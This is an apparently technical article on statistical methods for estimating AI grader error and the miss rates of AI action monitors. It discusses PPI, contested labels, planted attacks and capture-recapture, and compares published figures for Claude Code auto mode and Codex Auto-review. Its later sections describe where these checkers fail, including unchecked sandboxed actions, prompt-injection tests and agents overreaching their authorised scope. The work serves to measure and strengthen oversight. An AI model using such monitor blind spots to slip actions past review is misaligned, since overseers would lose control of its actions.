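If people label 200 random answers and find 140 correct and 60 incorrect, the margin of error is 6.7 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the grader as perfect would report 0.9 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so running the grader on more answers would hardly reduce it.

The same 200 human labels alone give a pass rate of 70%, with a slightly smaller margin of error of 6.4 points. Lee and colleagues show that if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to beat using the human labels alone, even with unlimited graded answers. When both are 90%, the correction is better only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

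Seven AI judges were tested on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone, although the stronger judges came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

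### What contested labels do to the correction

Now suppose that the evaluator checks a random 5% of the passes but sees the truth about a fail only when somebody protests. People protest 50% of the wrong fails and 5% of the right ones, so R is 10. The labels look like this:

| | Passes checked | Fails protested |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 315 | 350 |
| Incorrect answers | 30 | 120 |

Sensitivity now seems to be 315 / 665, or 47%, because a correct answer is ten times as likely to get a label if the grader failed it. The specificity happens to come out right, at 120 / 150 or 80%, because people protest right fails at the same 5% rate at which the evaluator checks passes. Putting both into the formula gives

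(0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.474 + 0.80 − 1) = 179%

An evaluator would notice a pass rate of 179% because it is impossible. A milder bias could be more dangerous. If people protested 15% of the wrong fails instead of 50%, sensitivity would appear to be 75% and the corrected pass rate would be 89%, which is believable but wrong by 19 points.

The random checks suggest that about 6,300 of the passes were correct. Of the 3,100 fails, at least 350 were wrong and at least 120 were correct. The true pass rate is therefore between 66.5% and 92.8%, ignoring sampling error in the checks.

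Checking a random 5% of the fails too would fix this, and it takes only 155 more labels. About 35 of those fails would be wrong and 120 right. Using these labels in place of the protests gives a sensitivity of 315 / 350, or 90%, and a pass rate of 70%.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. The evaluator averages the grader's scores over all the answers, then subtracts the grader's average error on a random sample that people have labelled:

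corrected average = average grader score − average of (grader score − human score) in the sample

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the random sample of 200 answers, the grader wrongly passes 12 and wrongly fails 14, so its average error is (12 − 14) / 200, or −1 percentage point. Subtracting that error from the grader's 69% pass rate gives a corrected rate of 70%. The margin of error is about 5.1 points, smaller than the 6.4 points from using the human labels alone.

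The subtraction works because the grader's average error in the labelled sample is a fair estimate of its average error across all cases. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the original method therefore needs labels that are missing completely at random. Unlike the doubly robust estimator, it gives every labelled case the same weight. Later versions allow the chance that a case is labelled to depend on recorded facts about it, if the evaluator knows or can estimate that chance.

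With the contested labels from the example, the grader's average error seems to be (30 − 350) / 815, or −39%, and the corrected pass rate is 108%. Other methods also go wrong on these labels:

| Method | Pass rate with random labels | Pass rate with contested labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled answers that are correct | 70% | 82% |
| Begg and Greenes's correction | 70% | 86% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 108% |
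| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 70% | 179% |

Begg and Greenes's correction allows an answer's chance of being labeled to depend on the grader's decision, but not on whether the answer is correct. The sensitivity-specificity correction allows that chance to depend on whether the answer is correct, but not on the grader's decision. Neither correction works here because whether a decision is protested depends on both.

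Song and colleagues tested for a similar failure using house-price data. They made expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a label as cheaper ones, then estimated how price relates to income and other factors. All the PPI methods they tried gave biased results, as did using only the labelled houses. The bias generally grew with the difference in labelling rates.

An evaluator can also spoil PPI by using the same labels to train the grader and to correct it. The grader does unusually well on the cases it was trained on, so its errors look too small. When Song and colleagues did this with their house-price model, intervals that should have contained the truth 90% of the time did so only about half the time for most of the quantities they estimated. When they trained the model on separate data, the intervals contained the truth close to 90% of the time. Rewriting a grading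 prompt after looking at the grader's mistakes on the labelled answers creates the same problem.

Plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone if the grader is poor. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

human average in the sample + λ × (grader average on unlabelled answers − grader average in the sample)

At λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The software sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example, λ is about 0.67 and the margin falls to 4.6 points. But with only a few labels, the software may set λ poorly and give a worse estimate than the human labels alone.

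### False findings from raw scores

Researchers often check that an AI grader agrees well with people on a small sample, then analyse its raw scores as if people had given them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to show how badly this can go wrong, and released evalstats, a software package that applies prediction-powered inference (PPI) to common statistical tests.

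Grader errors can cause a *false positive*, in which a test indicates a difference between two groups whose true scores are equal. A sound test does this 5% of the time at the usual threshold. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, but one writes longer answers. If the grader passes 90% of both models' correct answers, but 30% of wrong answers from the model with longer answers and 20% from the other, the observed pass rates are 72% and 69%. With 10,000 answers from each model, that difference would be highly significant on a standard test, and grading more answers would make the false finding look stronger.

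High agreement with people does not rule out false positives. For scores from 1 to 5, Arawjo found that false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on standard measures where 1 is perfect. The false positive rate returned to the normal 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a grader with high agreement makes few random errors, so there is little noise to hide a small but consistent bias in favour of one group.

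For pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, did reduce the risk of false positives. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. But when the grader was strongly biased, the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Tests that used PPI kept the rate close to 5% when the human labels were random.

Arawjo also tried the method on 860 real essays by American students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six AI graders scored the essays, and their average agreed with the human raters at 0.66, which researchers often call "substantial". But the AI graders' raw scores did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because they were too high for essays about being busy and slightly too low for those about distance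 learning.

After correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). To check whether this result depended on which essays were sampled, Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of essays. The corrected analysis reported a false finding in 3.7% of them, the same rate as an analysis using only the human scores.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a constructed example, a new prompt made a model's feedback better but shorter, and the grader gave longer text higher scores. The raw scores changed by only −0.08 points out of 25. Correcting them with 15 human-scored items for each prompt gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5.

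### How much a grader is worth

Correction is worthwhile only if the grader adds enough information to justify the effort. The amount depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones. With L human labels among N graded answers, the result is about as precise as this many human labels would be on their own:

L / (1 − ρ² × (1 − L/N))

In the running example, ρ² is 0.48, so 200 labels among 10,000 answers are worth about 378. Arawjo's simulations, which used 1,000 graded items, gave these results:

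| ρ² | Effect of adding the grader's scores |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | As little as 1.06 times as many human labels |
| 0.4 | About 1.6 times as many on average |
| 0.6 | About 2.3 times as many |

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader below 0.2. Even at 0.4, the grader may save people from marking only a small number of answers. For example, 30 human labels combined with 300 AI-graded answers are about as useful as 47 human labels, which is 17 more than people marked. By the formula, adding more AI-graded answers could not raise the total above the equivalent of 50 human labels.

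### When people label only suspicious answers

Arawjo simulated having people label only the answers where the grader seems to have made a mistake, with this selection applied at two strengths. False positives became more common in tests that compare separate groups, especially when the selection was strong. For three tests that compare scores on the same items, the false positive rate stayed near 5% on average, probably because the selection distorted both sets of scores in similar ways. These tests are safer when random labelling is impossible, though they don't make the selection harmless.

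The evalstats software can detect some selection by comparing the grader's scores on labelled and unlabelled answers. In the example with protests, the grader passed 42% of the labelled answers but 69% of all answers, so this comparison would reveal the selection.

This check can't detect selection among answers with the same score. Suppose the evaluator combines the 345 randomly checked passes with 155 of the protested fails. The grader passed exactly 69% of these labelled answers, so the check shows no problem. But about three quarters of the protested fails were mistakes, compared with 23% of all fails, so PPI gives a pass rate of 86% instead of 70%.

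### Choosing which judgments people verify

Choosing doubtful cases makes more sense when the aim is to correct individual judgments. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for AI judges that pick the better of two answers. The method estimates how likely a person is to agree with each choice and reverses those a person would probably reject.

AURA starts with a few choices that people have verified. A neural network learns what these have in common, and AURA adjusts its estimate for each uncertain choice using similar cases that it already treats as reliable. It then sends people some of the remaining doubtful choices to check, and repeats the process until the estimates stabilize.

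In simulations, AURA raised the share of correct choices from 74% to between 84% and 85%. The table shows its results on real coding questions, where accuracy means agreement with human preferences:

| AI judge | Comparisons | Judge alone | Four standard methods | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2,949 | 63.9% | 59.5% to 63.2%, with 590 human labels | 67.2%, with about 101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,884 | 53.7% | 53.8% to 59.2%, with 1,777 human labels | 77.7%, with about 279 |

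The gain for Qwen is large, but its accuracy varied by almost 10 points between runs. Choosing which cases people check doesn't seem to account for most of AURA's benefit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 66.9% when AURA chose the cases and to 66.4% when it drew them at random. Turning off the step that spreads evidence between similar cases cut accuracy to 53.4%.

AURA does not select cases at random, so an evaluator needs a separate random sample to measure the judge's accuracy or to find out whether AURA has helped. Zhang and colleagues could measure the improvement because their benchmarks already had human labels.

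Some of the simulations used non-random verification, but the chance of a check depended on recorded features of the comparison, so the labels were still missing at random. The simulations therefore don't establish that AURA would work with labels from protests, which are usually not missing at random.

### Limiting the grader's possible error rates

With only a few human labels, estimates of a grader's sensitivity and specificity can be far off by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by ruling out implausible values. They estimate how often a model fails, so they count a failure as a positive.

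The method first uses the human labels to set a range for each of the grader's error rates. For example, if the grader caught 16 of 20 failures that people had found, the method would limit its sensitivity to between about 67% and 87%. Within those limits, it then looks for the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that best fits all the data, including the answers that only the grader has graded.

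This reduced the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that used separate ranges for high-confidence and low-confidence grader answers reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. If nearly all of the mean squared error comes from random error, the largest reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more human labels.

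The ranges are deliberately narrow. Each is a 75% interval, so it has roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the true value, and a range that misses it can bias the result. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case where the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value, and found that more data does not eliminate the bias from a wrong value.

When failures are rare, mistakes about the false-alarm rate matter most. Suppose 5% of answers are failures, and the grader flags 80% of those and 10% of the good answers, so it flags 13.5% of all answers. If the evaluator wrongly assumes a false-alarm rate of 8%, the corrected failure rate is 7.6%. If the evaluator has the right false-alarm rate but assumes a sensitivity of 78%, the corrected rate is 5.1%.

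Contested labels would make the ranges themselves wrong. In the example with protests, the software would estimate that the grader passes between about 45% and 50% of correct answers, a range that excludes the true share of 90%.

The ranges can also come from an outside source, which avoids contested labels altogether. Suppose tests with an answer key show that the grader passes 85% to 95% of correct answers and fails 75% to 85% of incorrect ones. With an observed pass rate of 69%, applying the sensitivity-specificity correction to every combination in those ranges puts the true pass rate between 63% and 77%. This range is valid only if the grader is about as accurate in everyday use as it was in the tests.

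## Measuring what AI monitors miss

An AI monitor watches actions or content and flags or blocks whatever it classifies as harmful or unauthorised. Monitoring is an extreme case of missing labels. Staff usually investigate what a monitor flags, and users complain when it blocks something they wanted. But when it lets a harmful action through, nobody finds out unless someone notices the damage and traces it back. Harmful actions are also rare, so a random check of a few hundred unflagged actions will probably find no harmful ones, whereas a few hundred labels are often enough to correct a grader.

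### One million actions

Suppose a monitor screens 1,000,000 actions by an AI agent and flags 5,000. Staff investigate every flagged action and find that 800 were bad. Auditors then check a random 1,000 of the 995,000 unflagged actions and find nothing wrong. By the 3/n limit, up to 0.3% of the unflagged actions, or about 3,000, could still be bad. The monitor therefore caught between 21% (800 / 3,800) and 100% of the bad actions.

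The monitor's other rates are much more certain. Only 16% of its flags are correct, and it flags about 0.4% of harmless actions, whether it missed no harmful actions or 3,000. Its overall accuracy is between 99.3% and 99.6%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be more accurate, because the 4,200 false alarms outnumber the 800 catches.

More checks help, but slowly:

| Unflagged actions checked, all found harmless | Misses still possible | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
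|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 21% |
| 3,700 | about 800 | 50% |
| 10,000 | about 300 | 73% |
| 34,000 | about 90 | 90% |

Finding one bad action among the 1,000 checked would also leave a wide range for the monitor's sensitivity, from 13% to 97%. Known incidents give only an upper limit on it. If ten incidents were traced to missed actions, sensitivity would be at most 800 out of 810.

### Sampling by the monitor's score

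Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Misses are probably more common just below the threshold, so auditors can check those actions at a higher rate and weight the results. Suppose they split 1,000 checks evenly:

| Score of unflagged action | Actions | Checked | Found bad | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 200 |
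| Low | 985,000 | 500 | 0 | 0, but up to about 5,900 |

A simple random sample of 1,000 would usually have found none of the 200 high-scoring misses. Including them gives an estimated sensitivity of 800 / 1,000, or 80%. But that estimate assumes that nearly all low-scoring actions are safe. Without that assumption, the sensitivity could be as low as 12%.

A weaker assumption, which may be easier to defend, is that low-scoring actions are bad at no more than a hundredth of the rate of high-scoring ones. There are then at most 197 more misses, and the sensitivity is between 67% and 80%, ignoring sampling error in the 200. Even this assumption fails if the monitor doesn't detect some kind of harm at all, because it will then give those actions low scores.

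The permission checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produces a rough score of this kind. The checker, called auto mode, has a fast first stage that flags anything doubtful and a slower second stage that re-examines only the flagged actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for both:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
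| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

On these figures, about three fifths of the misses were actions that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. All the actions cleared this way make up only about 8% of what the checker lets through, so one picked at random is about 18 times as likely to be a miss as one picked from the rest. But an audit of these actions alone would not find the other two fifths of the misses.

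### Planted cases

Evaluators can make up for the shortage of real cases by planting their own. They show the monitor actions they know are bad, keep those actions from doing any damage, and count how many the monitor catches. If it misses 20 of 200, its miss rate is 10%, give or take about four percentage points. At that rate, the 800 real bad actions it caught would imply about 89 that it missed (800 × 0.1 / 0.9).

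This calculation assumes the monitor misses real cases as often as planted ones. Planted cases may be easier, because people who write them tend to choose clear examples of harm and drop the ones their colleagues disagree about. Real cases can be much less clear. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

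Planted cases can also be harder than real ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks were designed to make the checker fail, and Anthropic considers them more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. Apollo withheld some attacks, so Anthropic couldn't tune the checker to them. After Anthropic's fixes, the checker caught about half of the withheld attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic.

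The choice of test cases matters a great deal. The table applies five miss rates measured for Claude Code's checker to the example with 800 catches:

| Test cases | Miss rate | Misses implied by 800 catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 48 |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after the fixes | 7% | 60 |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 99 |
| 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | 164 |
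| 24 out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' study | 54% | 945 |

The estimated number of misses varies by a factor of 20 across the tests. Case difficulty doesn't explain all of this variation, because the tests also covered different kinds of harm and used different versions of the checker.

One way to check whether planted cases are too easy is to compare their scores with those of the real cases the monitor caught. If the planted cases score much higher, they are probably too easy. But this comparison leaves out the real cases the monitor missed, which are the ones the planted cases are supposed to represent.

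Repeating a planted case adds less information than planting a new one. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hidden instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. The 3/n limit would be 0.4% if every attempt were independent, but about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, because there would effectively be only 72 tests. The results also provide little evidence about the checker's own miss rate, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks themselves. Anthropic reports that only 0.09% succeeded without the checker.

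### Estimating the total from two detectors

Two monitors that screen the same actions can provide an estimate of how many bad actions both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Goldberg and Wittes (1978), in *The Estimation of False Negatives in Medical Screening*, applied it to disease screening, where patients whose tests are all negative usually aren't examined further.

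Suppose a second monitor screens the same million actions and staff investigate its flags too. The first monitor finds 800 bad actions, the second finds 500, and 400 appear on both lists. The first monitor therefore caught 400 of the second's 500, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all the other bad actions as well, the total is 800 / 0.8, or 1,000. In general,

total = found by the first × found by the second / found by both

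The two monitors together found 900 different bad actions out of an estimated total of about 1,000, so they both missed about 100. The margin of error due to chance in the estimated total is only about 31.

A bigger concern is that the formula assumes the monitors are independent, meaning that the second is equally likely to catch a bad action whether or not the first did. To relax this, let k be the odds that the second monitor catches a bad action that the first caught, divided by the odds that it catches one that the first missed. Then

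missed by both = k × found by the first only × found by the second only / found by both

| k | Missed by both | Total | First monitor's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 950 | 84% |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 3 | 300 | 1,200 | 67% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 42% |

When both monitors tend to miss the same things, k is above 1 and the simple formula overestimates how well they perform. The counts alone aren't enough to determine k, just as a log of appeals isn't enough to determine R.

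This can happen even if the monitors share no code or training data. Suppose there are 500 obvious bad actions, of which each monitor catches 95%, and 500 subtle ones, of which each catches 20%. Even if the monitors are independent within each group, the formula estimates a total of about 700 bad actions instead of 1,000, and each monitor seems to catch 82% of them when it catches 57.5%. Applying the formula to each group separately would fix this, if the evaluator could sort the cases. Grouping cannot correct for a kind of harm that neither monitor can detect, because it never appears on either list.

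Anthropic has published data that allow a test of the method against a known total. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. They blocked 143 of the commands. Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
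|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

An evaluator who didn't know how many commands had been planted would estimate the total at 937 × 143 / 137, or 978, with 35 missed by both. Both actually missed 110, about three times as many. The evaluator would conclude that auto mode caught 96% of the commands, when it caught 89%. Here k is about 3, perhaps because some of the commands looked more alarming than others to both people and software.

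Two monitors built on the same AI model would probably miss more of the same bad actions than a person and a model would. A better second detector might be a person who reads whole sessions, or a program that compares the files and databases before and after the agent's work. Both detectors must use the same definition of a bad action, or their lists will overlap too little and the estimated total will be too high.

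### What developers report about permission checkers

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their permission checkers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for Auto-review, the checker in Codex.

| Checker | Result | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions | Employees' everyday use |
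| Claude Code auto mode | Missed 17% of 52 actions that went too far | An employee denied the action, or someone flagged it afterwards |
| Claude Code auto mode | Missed 5.7% of 1,000 attempts to leak data | Synthetic cases |
| Codex Auto-review | Refused 0.9% of requests | Users had approved the requests |
| Codex Auto-review | Missed 9.7% of actions that went too far | Synthetic cases |
| Codex Auto-review | Missed 0.7% of actions prompted by hidden instructions | Synthetic cases |

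Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the only miss rate here based on real behaviour. But it comes from 52 contested cases, which leave out any action that went too far without anyone noticing, and the checker may be worst at catching those. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the checker's first stage, so the miss rate may be higher on new ones.

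The 0.7% miss rate depends on what counts as a bad action. It covers three types of attack, and when Trębacz and colleagues included other types of bad action, such as destructive deletions, the rate rose to 9.8%. They explain that Auto-review mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions. On that view, many of the additional misses were correct approvals.

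A miss rate also covers only the actions that reach the checker. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where Auto-review doesn't check actions. It checked the other 720 and refused seven. If a fifth of all harmful actions happened inside the sandbox, a checker that caught 90.3% of the rest would catch 72% of the total. Claude Code likewise lets an agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a review by its checker.

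*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside AI companies test separately whether monitors cover every internal use of a model and whether they would detect misbehaviour in those uses. Evaluators also need to check what happens after a monitor flags an action. If a monitor flags 95% of bad actions, an automatic filter passes on 80% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 90% of the flags they receive as bad actions, the whole system catches only 68% of bad actions.

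Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These rates depend partly on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common in both modes. Auto mode may well be safer, as the test with planted commands suggests, but these rates don't show by how much.

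### Labels that don't depend on the checker

The November 2026 study by Yang and colleagues avoids some of these problems, because its labels come from an existing benchmark's lists of permitted objects and don't depend on what the checker decided. The table sets the results for Codex beside those for the other two checkers:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
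|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorised actions slightly more often than forbidden ones, though none of the differences was statistically significant. These rates are far worse than the developers' own figures, largely because the requests left out most of the relevant rules. When Yang and colleagues added those rules to the requests, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of out-of-scope actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of authorised ones. Real users' instructions probably fall between these extremes, so neither set of figures is the miss rate in everyday use.

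The checkers are also inconsistent. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions the first time, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues submitted the same actions twice more. An evaluator with so few cases should run each one several times.

A low miss rate can also be an accident, so it doesn't by itself show that a checker has improved. When the researchers gave Claude Code's checker a stronger model, its misses fell from 10 to 1. But the new model had refused to answer at the second stage, and the product blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

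Another way to get independent labels is to write the rules before labelling. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models on 2,643 synthetic actions labelled blind against 28 rules. When the rules included examples of what they did and didn't cover, one model, Jev 1.14, caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%. It needlessly interrupted 4.8% of 252 harmless actions, down from 30.6%. At that rate, a million harmless actions would still produce 48,000 interruptions.

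### Whether a user's approval is a label

Users' decisions to approve or deny actions are convenient but unreliable labels, and OpenAI used approvals to measure how often Auto-review gets in the way. An experiment in August 2026 shows why they are unreliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass.

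| How participants supervised the assistant | Overreaching actions shown | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 238 | 40% |
| Decided only when a model referred an action to them | 308 | 46% |
| Decided when their own rules called for it | 199 | 67% |

The 67% comes from a selected group of decisions, because participants who wrote their own rules could ban a type of action outright and then never saw a request for it. When the actions that their rules automatically blocked or allowed are included, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead for these participants.

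A user who approves an action that the original request didn't authorise isn't necessarily making a mistake, because they may now want the action. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Using the clicks as labels would make even a perfect checker appear to make errors. Participants in that group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions and about 352 of the 374 necessary ones. A checker that blocked every overreaching action and nothing else would block 96 of the 448 actions participants approved, an apparent false-block rate of 21%. It would also let through 22 of the 164 they denied, an apparent miss rate of 13%.

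The same problem affects the 0.9% figure for Auto-review. Suppose users approve 990 proper requests and 5 improper ones, and the checker refuses 9 of these 995. If 4 of the 9 are improper, the checker wrongly blocks only 5 of the 990 proper requests, or 0.5%. The fifth improper request, which the checker approves, would count as a success.

Approvals also become less informative as people tire. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and that its paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. To produce a usable label, someone other than the user should compare the action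 with the original request, without seeing what the user or the checker decided.
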